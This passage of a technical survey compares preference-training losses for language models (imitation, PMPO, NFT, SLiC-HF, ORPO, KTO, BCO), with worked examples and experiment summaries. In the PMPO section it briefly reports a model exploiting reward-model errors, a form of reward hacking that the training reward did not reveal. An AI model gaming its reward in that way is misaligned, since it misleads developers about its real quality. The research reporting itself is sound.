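*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), from the line of work that identified squeezing, describes an unusual remedy, which is to fine-tune the model on both the winning and the losing outputs before DPO. This makes the losing outputs more probable, so DPO is no longer penalising outputs that were already improbable. The remedy requires an extra round of training and deliberately teaches the model its bad answers first. That is tolerable when the bad answer is a wrong sum, since DPO follows immediately. A developer whose losing outputs are abusive or dangerous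 would have to be very confident that DPO removes everything the model learned from them in the extra round.

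## Losses that imitate winning outputs and penalise losing ones

Penalising losing outputs does less damage when another term in the loss limits where the probability taken from them can go. Several losses have such a limit built in, through a supervised term that imitates winning outputs, a KL penalty, or both. One of them, PMPO, can be solved by hand for the four-output example. The solution shows that the weight on losing outputs also determines what happens to unlabelled outputs.

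### Imitation alone

Let $S$ stand for the event that an output wins. The model's chance of winning on a prompt is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its chance of winning. Real models have far too many outputs for anyone to compute that sum. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method in statistics, works on a lower bound instead. For any probability distribution $q$ over outputs,

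$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,p(S|y,x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)\,p(S|y,x)}{q(y)}$$

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, apply the method to language models in two alternating steps. The expectation step holds the model fixed at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and picks the $q$ that makes the two sides equal:

$$\hat q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,p(S|y,x)}{Z}$$

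where $Z$ is the reference model's chance of winning. The maximisation step holds $\hat q$ fixed and trains the model to raise the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ under it. With binary labels, $p(S|y,x)$ is either 1 or 0, so the second step is just supervised fine-tuning on the winning outputs. If B and C had both won, $\hat q$ would give them 0.6 and 0.4, the same 3:2 ratio as before. With B as the only known win, it gives B everything.

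Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models to sample many answers to each of 7,500 maths problems and 2,342 programming problems, fine-tuned the models on the correct answers, and repeated the process. The resulting models beat models fine-tuned on human-written solutions, and their pass@k rose too. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting a small set of problems. Each round restarted from the base model, because continuing from the previous round's model gave similar results on the trained tasks but worse results on other tasks.

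Several other methods are variants of this loop. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) runs it once. RAFT runs it on small batches and keeps the highest-reward sample for each prompt. STaR generates one answer per problem, and when that answer is wrong, it gives the model the correct answer and has it produce the reasoning. In early tests, Singh and colleagues found that giving the model the correct answer produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. A verifier that checks only the answer would label these solutions as wins.

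Imitation can also be derived from expected reward, as Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. The proof, set out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), relies on the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the ratio of an output's new probability to its reference probability. If B, with a reference probability of 0.3, is the only winning output, the chance of winning is $0.3u$ and imitation maximises a lower bound on it, $0.3(1+\log u)$. The two are equal at the start. When B's probability reaches 0.6, the bound is 0.51, and when it reaches 1, the bound is only 0.66. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how the bound loosens as the model moves away from its reference, and explains that Qin and Springenberg counter this by weighting each winning output by $u$, within limits.

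Imitation does not use A's label, so its target is (0, 1, 0, 0) whether A lost or nobody judged it. A prompt contributes nothing if all its samples fail, although such prompts are often the ones the model most needs to improve on.

The gain from one round of imitation is also limited. Zhang and Ranganath calculate how often a model that perfectly imitates the preferred outputs would beat the initial model, when both outputs in each preference pair come from that initial model. Each output has an average chance of winning a comparison with another, and the win rate is 0.5 plus twice the variance of this chance across the initial model's outputs. If all outputs are equally good, the variance is zero and imitation gains nothing. If a judge strictly ranks a very large number of outputs, the chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 0.67. A stricter filter,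 such as keeping only outputs that beat most of the others, can raise the win rate.

In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, imitation came close to its predicted win rate, while reinforcement learning fell well short of its higher predicted rate. Training therefore gets closer to the maximum win rate with imitation, which partly makes up for that maximum being lower.

### Writing success as one minus failure

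Abdolmaleki and colleagues derived PMPO, or preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, to bring losing outputs into the same framework. They start from the fact that an output either wins or fails, so $p(S|y,x) = 1 - p(F|y,x)$, where $F$ stands for failure. Putting this into $\hat q$ splits the imitation objective in two:

$$\sum_y \hat q(y)\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big[\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,p(F|y,x)\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big]$$

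The first sum is the negative of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, plus a constant that training cannot change. The second is the average log-likelihood of the losing outputs, multiplied by $Z_F$, the total probability of losing outputs under the reference model. Rescaling so that the average has a weight of one leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{losing}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \frac{1}{Z_F}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

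This loss is a penalty on losing outputs plus a KL penalty whose direction and weight both follow from the substitution. The weight is 2.5 if losing outputs have a total reference probability of 0.4, but rises to 20 if they have 0.05, because there is more good behaviour to preserve.

The rescaling doesn't change the best solution for a single prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts relative to others. Abdolmaleki and colleagues make a further simplification by replacing $1/Z_F$, which differs from prompt to prompt, with a single constant $\beta$. They then combine the result with the imitation objective:

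$$\mathcal{J} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{winning}}[\log\pi_\theta] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{losing}}[\log\pi_\theta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Training maximises $\mathcal{J}$. Winning and losing outputs are averaged separately, so $\alpha$ sets the total weight of each set, not the weight of each output. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three losing outputs for every winning one, the two sets have equal total weight, and each losing output has one third the weight of a winning one, which is a negative weight ratio of one third.

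When every output is labelled, the win-based and failure-based versions have the same target. When some labels are missing, the win-based version counts an unlabelled output as a non-win and removes it, while the failure-based version counts it as a non-failure and keeps it. $\alpha$ sets a compromise between these two assumptions.

### Solving the four-output example

Treat the four probabilities as free numbers that only have to add up to one. Expanding the KL penalty turns the whole objective into a weighted sum of log-probabilities, with these weights:

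$$w_A = 0.4\beta - (1-\alpha), \quad w_B = 0.3\beta + \alpha, \quad w_C = 0.2\beta, \quad w_D = 0.1\beta$$

If none of the weights is negative, the best distribution gives each output its share of the total weight, which is $\beta + 2\alpha - 1$. For an unlabelled output, this means

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2\alpha - 1}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

In each row of the table below, $\beta$ is $(1-\alpha)/0.4$, the value at which A's weight is zero. The last column gives the factor that multiplies the probability of each unlabelled output.

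| α | β | A | B | C | D | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.875 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

The losing output, A, has zero probability in every row, and the rows differ only in how its original 0.4 is redistributed. At $\alpha = 0.5$, all of it goes to B, and the unlabelled outputs C and D keep their original probabilities. With more weight on wins, B also takes probability from C and D. With more weight on losing outputs, C and D gain probability, even though the labels contain no evidence that they are good. With losing labels only, the solution is the reference model with A removed and the other probabilities scaled up.

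A larger $\beta$ keeps the losing output's probability above zero. With losing labels only and $\beta = 5$, the solution is (0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125). With $\beta = 2$ there is no finite solution. As A's probability approaches zero, the penalty on A improves the objective by $-\log\pi_\theta(A)$, which grows without limit, and the KL penalty offsets only 80% of that improvement. Training would keep lowering A's logit for as long as it ran.

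Abdolmaleki and colleagues give $\beta > 1-\alpha$ as the condition for stable learning. In the example with losing labels only, this means $\beta > 1$. Setting $\beta = 2$ meets that condition but does not make learning stable, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The full condition for a finite objective here is $\beta \ge (1-\alpha)/Z_F$, which is hardest to meet on prompts where the model rarely fails. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a prompt with a 5% failure rate needs $\beta$ of at least 10. At that value, on a prompt like the example, A would fall only from 0.4 to 0.35.

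The usual direction of the KL divergence would not work in this table at any $\beta$, because it stays finite as A's probability falls to zero, while the gain from penalising A grows without limit.

### From the table to a network

These solutions treat outputs as independent entries in a table. Training a network changes many outputs at once, so likelihood displacement can still lower B while the objective improves. The algebra also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the solution.

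The table also assumes that the labelled losing outputs represent all losing outputs. If the data for a prompt instead contain one losing answer with a reference probability of one in a million, keeping the objective finite at $\alpha = 0$ would require a $\beta$ of a million. Most long answers are far less probable than that, so stability in practice must depend partly on other measures, such as stopping training before the penalty does harm.

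The KL penalty is difficult to compute because it covers every possible output. Estimating it from only the labelled samples would be dangerous. In the example, an estimate that included A and B but missed C and D would give C and D zero weight, and both would lose all their probability. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore compute the divergence exactly at each token, comparing the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and add up the results along outputs sampled from the reference model. This covers every possible next token at each point in the sampled text, but not the text that would have followed a different token. In a robot-stacking experiment where exact probabilities weren't available, they estimated the divergence from a large amount of unlabelled data.

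### PMPO on a language model

For their language experiment, Abdolmaleki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open Google model from 2024, on 500,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They went through the prompts once, in about 4,000 updates, and sampled four outputs for each. A reward model trained on human preferences ranked the four, and they labelled the top two as winning and the bottom two as losing.

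Training with both terms raised the reward faster than training with either alone, and was competitive with DPO on the best and worst of the four. The model could learn from losing outputs alone, but only with a sufficiently large $\beta$. With winning outputs alone, $\beta$ hardly affected stability. Results were similar in simulated control tasks. Learning from losing outputs alone required $\beta$ above 1, while learning from both worked over a wider range but was best above 0.5.

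The model trained with the combined loss was also the fastest to exploit errors in the reward model. GPT-4, used as an independent judge on held-out prompts, preferred the fine-tuned model to the original Gemma, but its win rate fell midway through training, when it picked up a pathological behaviour that the reward model scored highly. Anyone using only the reward to decide when to stop training would have missed this decline. The negative term seems to move the model faster towards whatever the labels favour, including outputs they favour by mistake.

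The labels in this experiment were relative, so two of the four outputs counted as losing even if all four were good. Good outputs can also be labelled as losing when researchers split preference pairs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from ranked samples with this loss, but is weaker evidence that the same holds for thumbs-down clicks or failed unit tests.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 in most of their experiments with both terms, although in the table an output that always landed in the bottom half would need $\beta$ of at least 1. Their models still learned, perhaps because the researchers replaced the reference model at intervals and drew new samples during training, so the penalty did not act on the same outputs indefinitely. They advise starting with $\alpha = 0.5$ if both kinds of label are equally reliable, and raising $\beta$ as the weight on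 losing outputs grows.

### Two later uses of the idea

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used PMPO to train Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside a learned simulation of the video game Minecraft. They counted an action as winning if it led to at least the return the agent had predicted, and as losing otherwise. Ignoring the size of the difference stops tasks with large rewards from dominating. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.3, and used the usual direction of the KL divergence, for which the table has no finite solution. Fresh samples probably help here too, since the agent seldom draws an action it has already made rare. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data, but that result depends on the whole system, so it is weak evidence for this loss in particular.

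For maths problems, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use the identity between success and failure differently. If a model answers a question correctly at rate $r$, its output distribution is a mixture of a distribution over right answers, with weight $r$, and one over wrong answers, with weight $1-r$. Any candidate for the first therefore implies a version of the second:

$$\pi^-_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x) - r\,\pi_\theta(y|x)}{1-r}$$

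where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the samples. NFT imitates wrong answers with $\pi^-_\theta$, which indirectly lowers their probability under $\pi_\theta$. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the wrong answers alone would be enough to recover the distribution over right ones.

Unlike a plain penalty, NFT limits the gain from lowering a wrong answer's probability, even without a KL penalty. Suppose the verifier in the example passes only B, so $r = 0.3$. The implied probability of A among wrong answers starts at 0.4 and rises to at most 0.57, when $\pi_\theta(A)$ is zero. The push on A's logit shrinks from 0.26 at the start to 0.003 once A's probability is 0.004. However, NFT needs a label for every sample to estimate $r$, and it skips questions on which all samples pass or all fail.

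In tests on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT clearly beat imitating only correct answers and matched or beat GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that imitation had lagged behind reinforcement learning on these tasks mainly because it discarded the wrong answers.

### Adding imitation to pairwise losses

Losses for preference pairs already penalise the losing output. Adding a term that imitates the winning output helps prevent likelihood displacement, in which the winning output's probability falls during training. The simplest version adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ to the DPO loss.

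*SLiC-HF* (2023) combines imitation with a ranking term that has a margin $\delta$:

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}|x)$$

Once the preferred output leads by $\delta$, the ranking term is zero. The second term trains the model to imitate a target output, which can be the preferred output or another, such as an answer from the earlier supervised data. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes this term as a way to keep the model from straying from its fine-tuned starting point. A target from the supervised data serves that purpose but does not directly keep the preferred output's probability from falling.

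*ORPO* (2024) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage without a reference model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it out, the loss is

$$-\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the two outputs' probabilities per token, averaged geometrically so that length matters less. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the ranking term instead of the imitation term.

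The loss compares odds instead of probabilities. *ORPO* argues that when the model has not yet been fine-tuned, a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected tokens too strongly. Raising the preferred output's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 0.69 to its log-probability but 1.25 to its log-odds. More of the required gap between the two outputs can therefore come from raising the preferred output's probability, and less from lowering the rejected output's.

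The next table shows these losses for the two changes from the earlier DPO example. In the first, B's probability doubles. In the second, B's probability halves and the freed probability goes to C and D in proportion. All values of $\lambda$ are 1, DPO's $\beta$ is 0.1, and SLiC-HF has a margin of 1 with B as its target. PMPO has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.25$, and its sign is reversed so that lower is better.

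| Loss | Start | A 0.10, B 0.60 | A 0.04, B 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DPO plus imitation | 1.90 | 1.11 | 2.51 |
| SLiC-HF | 2.49 | 0.51 | 1.90 |
| ORPO | 2.14 | 0.58 | 2.11 |
| PMPO | 0.14 | −0.46 | 0.38 |

With an imitation term, every loss is much lower after the first change than after the second, whereas plain DPO gives nearly the same loss for both. Yet the SLiC-HF and ORPO losses are still lower after the second change than at the starting point. The imitation term penalises B's decline, but a large enough improvement in the ranking term can outweigh that penalty. To rule out the second change in this example, SLiC-HF needs an imitation weight above 1.86 and ORPO needs a ranking weight below 0.95, while an imitation weight of 0.11 is enough for DPO. This may be one reason why imitation terms worked in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues but did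 not protect arithmetic performance under SLiC-HF in the comparison by Mao and colleagues.

A penalty based on pairs alone doesn't solve the problem either. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) penalises the squared gap between the two outputs' log ratios to the reference model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that, apart from this penalty, IPO's loss matches PMPO's at $\alpha = 0.5$ up to a constant factor. Before weighting, IPO's penalty is 4.3 for the first change, which is the good one, and 2.6 for the second. PMPO's KL penalty is 0.35 for the first and 0.83 for the second, because it also depends on the growth of C and D.

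The imitation term and the KL penalty thus preserve different outputs. Imitation makes the winning output, or whichever target the developer picks, more likely and all others less likely, so taken to its limit it would remove C and D along with A. The KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model could already produce, including unlabelled answers that may be good and losing answers that training is supposed to remove.

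## Scoring each output against a reference point: KTO and BCO

DPO compares the log ratio of a winning output with that of its losing partner. An output with only a binary label has no partner, so Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and binary classifier optimisation (BCO) compare its log ratio with a reference point, a single number shared by many outputs. Training pushes the log ratios of winning outputs above this number and those of losing outputs below it.

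### KTO's loss

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, grow less sensitive to changes further from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this to language model outputs. They replaced the theory's original power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function $\sigma$. With $\rho(y)$ again for an output's log ratio to the reference model, the value of an output is

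$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is winning} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is losing} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_D - v$ over winning outputs and $\lambda_U - v$ over losing ones. The reference point $z_0$ is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the average log ratio of the model's own outputs. A larger $\beta$ makes the value level off sooner, and 0.1 is the usual setting. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable") are both 1 by default, and changing them can alter benchmark scores considerably.

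In the four-output example, all log ratios and $z_0$ start at zero, so A and B each contribute 0.5 to the loss. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training moves A's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 and B's from 0.3 to 0.6. The reference point $z_0$ rises to 0.28. B's log ratio is 0.69, which is 0.42 above the reference point, and its loss falls to 0.40. A's log ratio is −1.39, which is 1.66 below the reference point, and its loss falls to 0.16.

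According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, if the model raises the log ratio of a winning output in a crude way that also increases the divergence, the reference point $z_0$ rises too, and the loss improves little. But they don't pass gradients through $z_0$, to keep training stable, so no update directly reduces the divergence. The reference point only changes how strongly each labelled output affects the update, which makes it a weaker constraint than the KL penalty in PMPO.

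The psychology motivates the formula but isn't evidence that it works. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't perceive the quality of text the way they perceive monetary gambles.

### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the outputs already in the batch, but pairs each prompt with the output written for the next one. For $m$ prompts, the pairs are $(x_1,y_2), (x_2,y_3), \dots, (x_m,y_1)$, and the estimate is

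$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\Big)$$

where $y_{m+1}$ means $y_1$. The mismatch is deliberate. People often choose the outputs in a dataset as especially good or bad answers to their own prompts, so their log ratios on those prompts are unusually large in one direction or the other.

The estimate is biased because it averages over dataset texts paired with the wrong prompts, whereas the true divergence averages over the model's own answers to the right prompts. It can be too low if the model learns to make the losing texts less likely after any prompt. The floor at zero adds an upward bias. If the averages in two batches are −0.3 and 0.2, their mean is −0.05, but the floor changes −0.3 to 0, which raises the mean to 0.1. A divergence can't be negative, so the floor removes impossible values and makes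 the estimate less noisy.

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by noting that people's own reference points are also biased towards whatever they have judged recently. That fits the method's psychological motivation but is no reason to expect better training. More usefully, they advise that if supervised fine-tuning on the same winning outputs came first, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so a developer can set it to zero and save the extra computation.

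### Which examples KTO ignores

Write $u = \beta(\rho(y) - z_0)$ for an output's scaled distance from the reference point. In KTO, the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is multiplied by

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$$

with the sign depending on the label. The product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is 0.25 at the reference point, 0.105 two units away and about 0.018 four units away, in either direction. A winning output far above the reference point has already been learned, so further training on it would be wasted. A winning output far below it is one the model has moved away from despite the label, and KTO nearly ignores this output as well.

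One unit of $u$ can correspond to a very large change in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, four units mean a log ratio 40 away from $z_0$. If $z_0$ is near zero, a 200-token answer reaches this when its log ratio falls by 0.2 per token, which means each token loses about 18% of its probability on average. A short answer would need a much larger change per token for its weight to drop as much.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that ignoring such outputs protects the model from wrong labels. Suppose a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on an abusive reply, but the dataset marks many similar replies as losing. Training lowers the probability of all these replies, including the mislabelled one. As the mislabelled reply's log ratio falls, its label has less and less effect on training.

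An unusual but correct solution can look just like a wrongly labelled output. If most answers that resemble it are wrong, training lowers its probability along with theirs, and KTO then stops learning from the label that would have corrected this. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore underfit complex behaviour, and they suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes over the data. A smaller $\beta$ lets KTO learn from a wider range of log ratios, but this also applies to outputs with wrong labels.

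The protection also takes time to develop. At the start of training every output has a log ratio of zero, so wrong labels, hard examples and easy ones all get the full factor of 0.25. This includes losing outputs that were already very improbable, which are the easy negatives that cause squeezing.

Another argument for KTO is how it handles contradictory labels. Suppose 55 of 100 judges prefer B to A, and the reference model gives B a probability of 0.3 and A a probability of 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's best solution makes the ratio of B to A equal to $(0.55/0.45) \times (0.3/0.4)$, or 0.92, so A remains more likely although most judges prefer B. KTO, with equal weights and each comparison split into a win and a loss, always moves the ratio towards the majority's choice. The difference matters less in practice, because with $\beta = 0.1$ the reference model would have to favour A by more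 than seven to one for DPO to leave A ahead. KTO also treats a narrow majority much like a large one, since both push the model towards the same extreme, at different speeds. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### KTO compared with DPO

In their main experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on one pass through UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

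| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, logarithm of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO, linear value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, and it kept most of that lead when trained on only one output per prompt, which halved the data. But the two methods were within a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and programming, and KTO did worse on question answering in several languages, scoring 31.2 against DPO's 36.5.

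Removing the reference point lowered KTO's scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$ in the value function lowered them more and removed most of KTO's lead. With $\log\sigma$, the loss no longer ignores outputs on the wrong side of the reference point. This comparison is the experiment's closest test of the argument about wrong labels, though it doesn't show that the ignored labels were wrong.

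With a linear value function, an output's weight in the gradient does not shrink as its reward moves away from the reference point, and the negative term becomes the plain penalty on log-probability described earlier. BBH accuracy fell to 6.1, although the chat win rate stayed above DPO's.

Human judges also favoured KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with KTO and with DPO on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and asked annotators to compare each model's answers with the dataset's own. The KTO model won 72.9% of 214 comparisons and the DPO model 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

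Later comparisons by other groups don't reproduce a general advantage for KTO. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct results given earlier, Mao and colleagues found KTO 16 points behind DPO in chat and 8 points ahead in arithmetic. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, with GPT-4o as the judge. KTO beat supervised fine-tuning but fell short of DPO in most configurations.

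Jung and colleagues proposed BCO as a rival to KTO, so they had a stake in the comparison. They also kept nearly all training settings the same across methods, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. The shared settings may have put KTO at a disadvantage, but they can't fully explain the disagreement, because KTO still came out ahead in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, which mostly used DPO's learning rate too.

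*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared KTO and DPO on program code, using labels closer to natural binary ones: whether each program passed. Both methods drew on the same pool of candidate programs, but DPO received pairs of one passing and one failing program, while KTO could also use programs without a counterpart. KTO was ahead on five of the seven reported scores and DPO on two, and the largest gap was 1.2 percentage points. KTO's pass rates varied between training runs with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points, so most of these gaps are too small to be strong evidence for either method.

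The evidence suggests that KTO and DPO perform about equally well overall, and which does better depends on the model, the data and the test. Matching DPO is enough to make KTO useful to a developer with unpaired labels, which DPO can't use.

### BCO's classifier

BCO trains a classifier to predict from a prompt and an output whether the label is a win. It uses the language model's own scaled log ratio, $r(y) = \beta\rho(y)$, as the classifier's score, and $\sigma(r(y))$ as the predicted probability of a win. Because there is no separate classifier, minimizing the standard cross-entropy loss trains the language model itself.

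For one winning and one losing output, Jung and colleagues prove that this loss is always greater than DPO's:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) \;<\; -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(y_l)\big)$$

The inequality follows from expanding both sides. The left side is $\log(1 + e^{-r(y_w)+r(y_l)})$. Combining the two logarithms on the right gives the same expression with $e^{-r(y_w)} + e^{r(y_l)}$ added inside the logarithm. Both added terms are positive, so the right side is larger. Lowering the classification loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classification loss scores each output separately. At the start of training, the DPO loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the classification loss is $\log 4$, or 1.39.

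The classification loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but the bound is only informative when the two are close. Suppose the winning output has a score of −1 and the losing output −3, which is common when training has made both less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap of 2, and it is 0.13. The classification loss is 1.36, almost all of it from the winning output, which the classifier predicts to be losing.

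BCO closes much of this gap by subtracting a number $\delta$ from every score. DPO's loss doesn't change, because $\delta$ cancels in the difference, and the classification loss remains an upper bound on it for any $\delta$. The extra terms are smallest when $\delta$ is midway between the two scores. In this example the midpoint is −2, so the shifted scores are 1 and −1 and the classification loss falls to 0.63. Unpaired data have no pairs to take midpoints from, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average winning score and the average losing score, smoothed with a moving average during training.

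Jung and colleagues found that the unshifted classifier beat supervised fine-tuning in every case but did worse than DPO, while the shifted version usually matched DPO. In a separate test with StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, the shift raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from 12.2% to 13.8%. Also correcting for differences between the prompts in the winning and losing sets raised it to 16.2%.

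They also used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of answers on a five-point scale. For BCO and KTO, they labelled answers with the top rating as winning and all others as losing. For DPO, they paired the higher-rated answer to each prompt with the lower-rated one. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones. The labelling may partly explain these results, because only DPO was trained to favour the better of two mediocre answers.

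*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) derives a closer link between DPO and binary labels. If the loss covers comparisons between all possible outputs, it has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first term raises or lowers each output's log-likelihood according to how often that output beats the others, and it works equally well with binary labels. The second keeps the model near its reference and doesn't depend on the preferences. In practice, DPO calculates both terms from labelled pairs only, and Guo and colleagues attribute likelihood displacement to calculating the second term this way.

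### Where the reference point should be

KTO's reference point can't go below zero, and Jung and colleagues consider this a flaw. When the labelled outputs come from the reference model, their average log ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative once the model changes at all. Keeping the reference point at or above zero therefore tends to limit how much the model changes. After the change in the running example (A to 0.1, B to 0.6), KTO's exact reference point is 0.28 and BCO's, with $\beta = 1$, is −0.35.

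The restriction also has a benefit, since it increases the penalty for lowering the probability of winning outputs. The next table gives the total loss on A and B for the two changes used earlier, with $\beta = 1$ throughout and the exact $z_0$ for KTO. In the second change, B's probability halves and the unlabelled outputs C and D gain probability.

| Loss | Start | A 0.10, B 0.60 | A 0.04, B 0.15 |
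|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| KTO | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, no shift | 1.39 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| BCO | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

All four losses fall after the second change, so none of them rules out likelihood displacement. The unshifted classifier separates the two changes most clearly. The shift that brings BCO closer to DPO also makes it nearly as tolerant of displacement as DPO. KTO lies in between at this large $\beta$, but at the usual 0.1 its losses for the two changes are almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.96. This is because the logistic function is almost a straight line near its centre, so $z_0$ cancels between one winning and one losing output, and KTO, like DPO, depends mainly on the gap between them.

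### KTO and BCO in practice

The clearest practical difference between KTO and BCO is how they treat an output on the wrong side of the reference point. The table gives the gradient factor for a winning output, before multiplying by $\beta$. For a losing output, the columns are in reverse order.

| Scaled distance from reference point | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
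| BCO | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

Both methods stop training on outputs the model has already learned, but BCO, unlike KTO, trains hardest on the outputs the model gets most wrong. BCO therefore suits reliable labels, such as those from a thorough set of unit tests, while KTO suits labels from clicks when many are careless. The methods also differ when labels on the same output conflict. If 80% of the labels are wins, BCO's loss is lowest when the predicted chance of a win is 0.8. KTO's loss, with equal weights, is the absolute difference between label and prediction, so its average over these labels is lowest at a prediction of 1. KTO thus disregards the minority of labels, which helps if they are mistakes but discards information if they reflect real disagreement.

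The value function and the reference point are separate choices, and researchers have tried several combinations:

| Reference point | Logistic value | Logarithm of logistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | KTO without $z_0$ | Classifier, no shift |
| Mismatched outputs, at least zero | KTO | KTO, logarithm of $\sigma$ |
| Average of labelled outputs | Jindal and colleagues | BCO |

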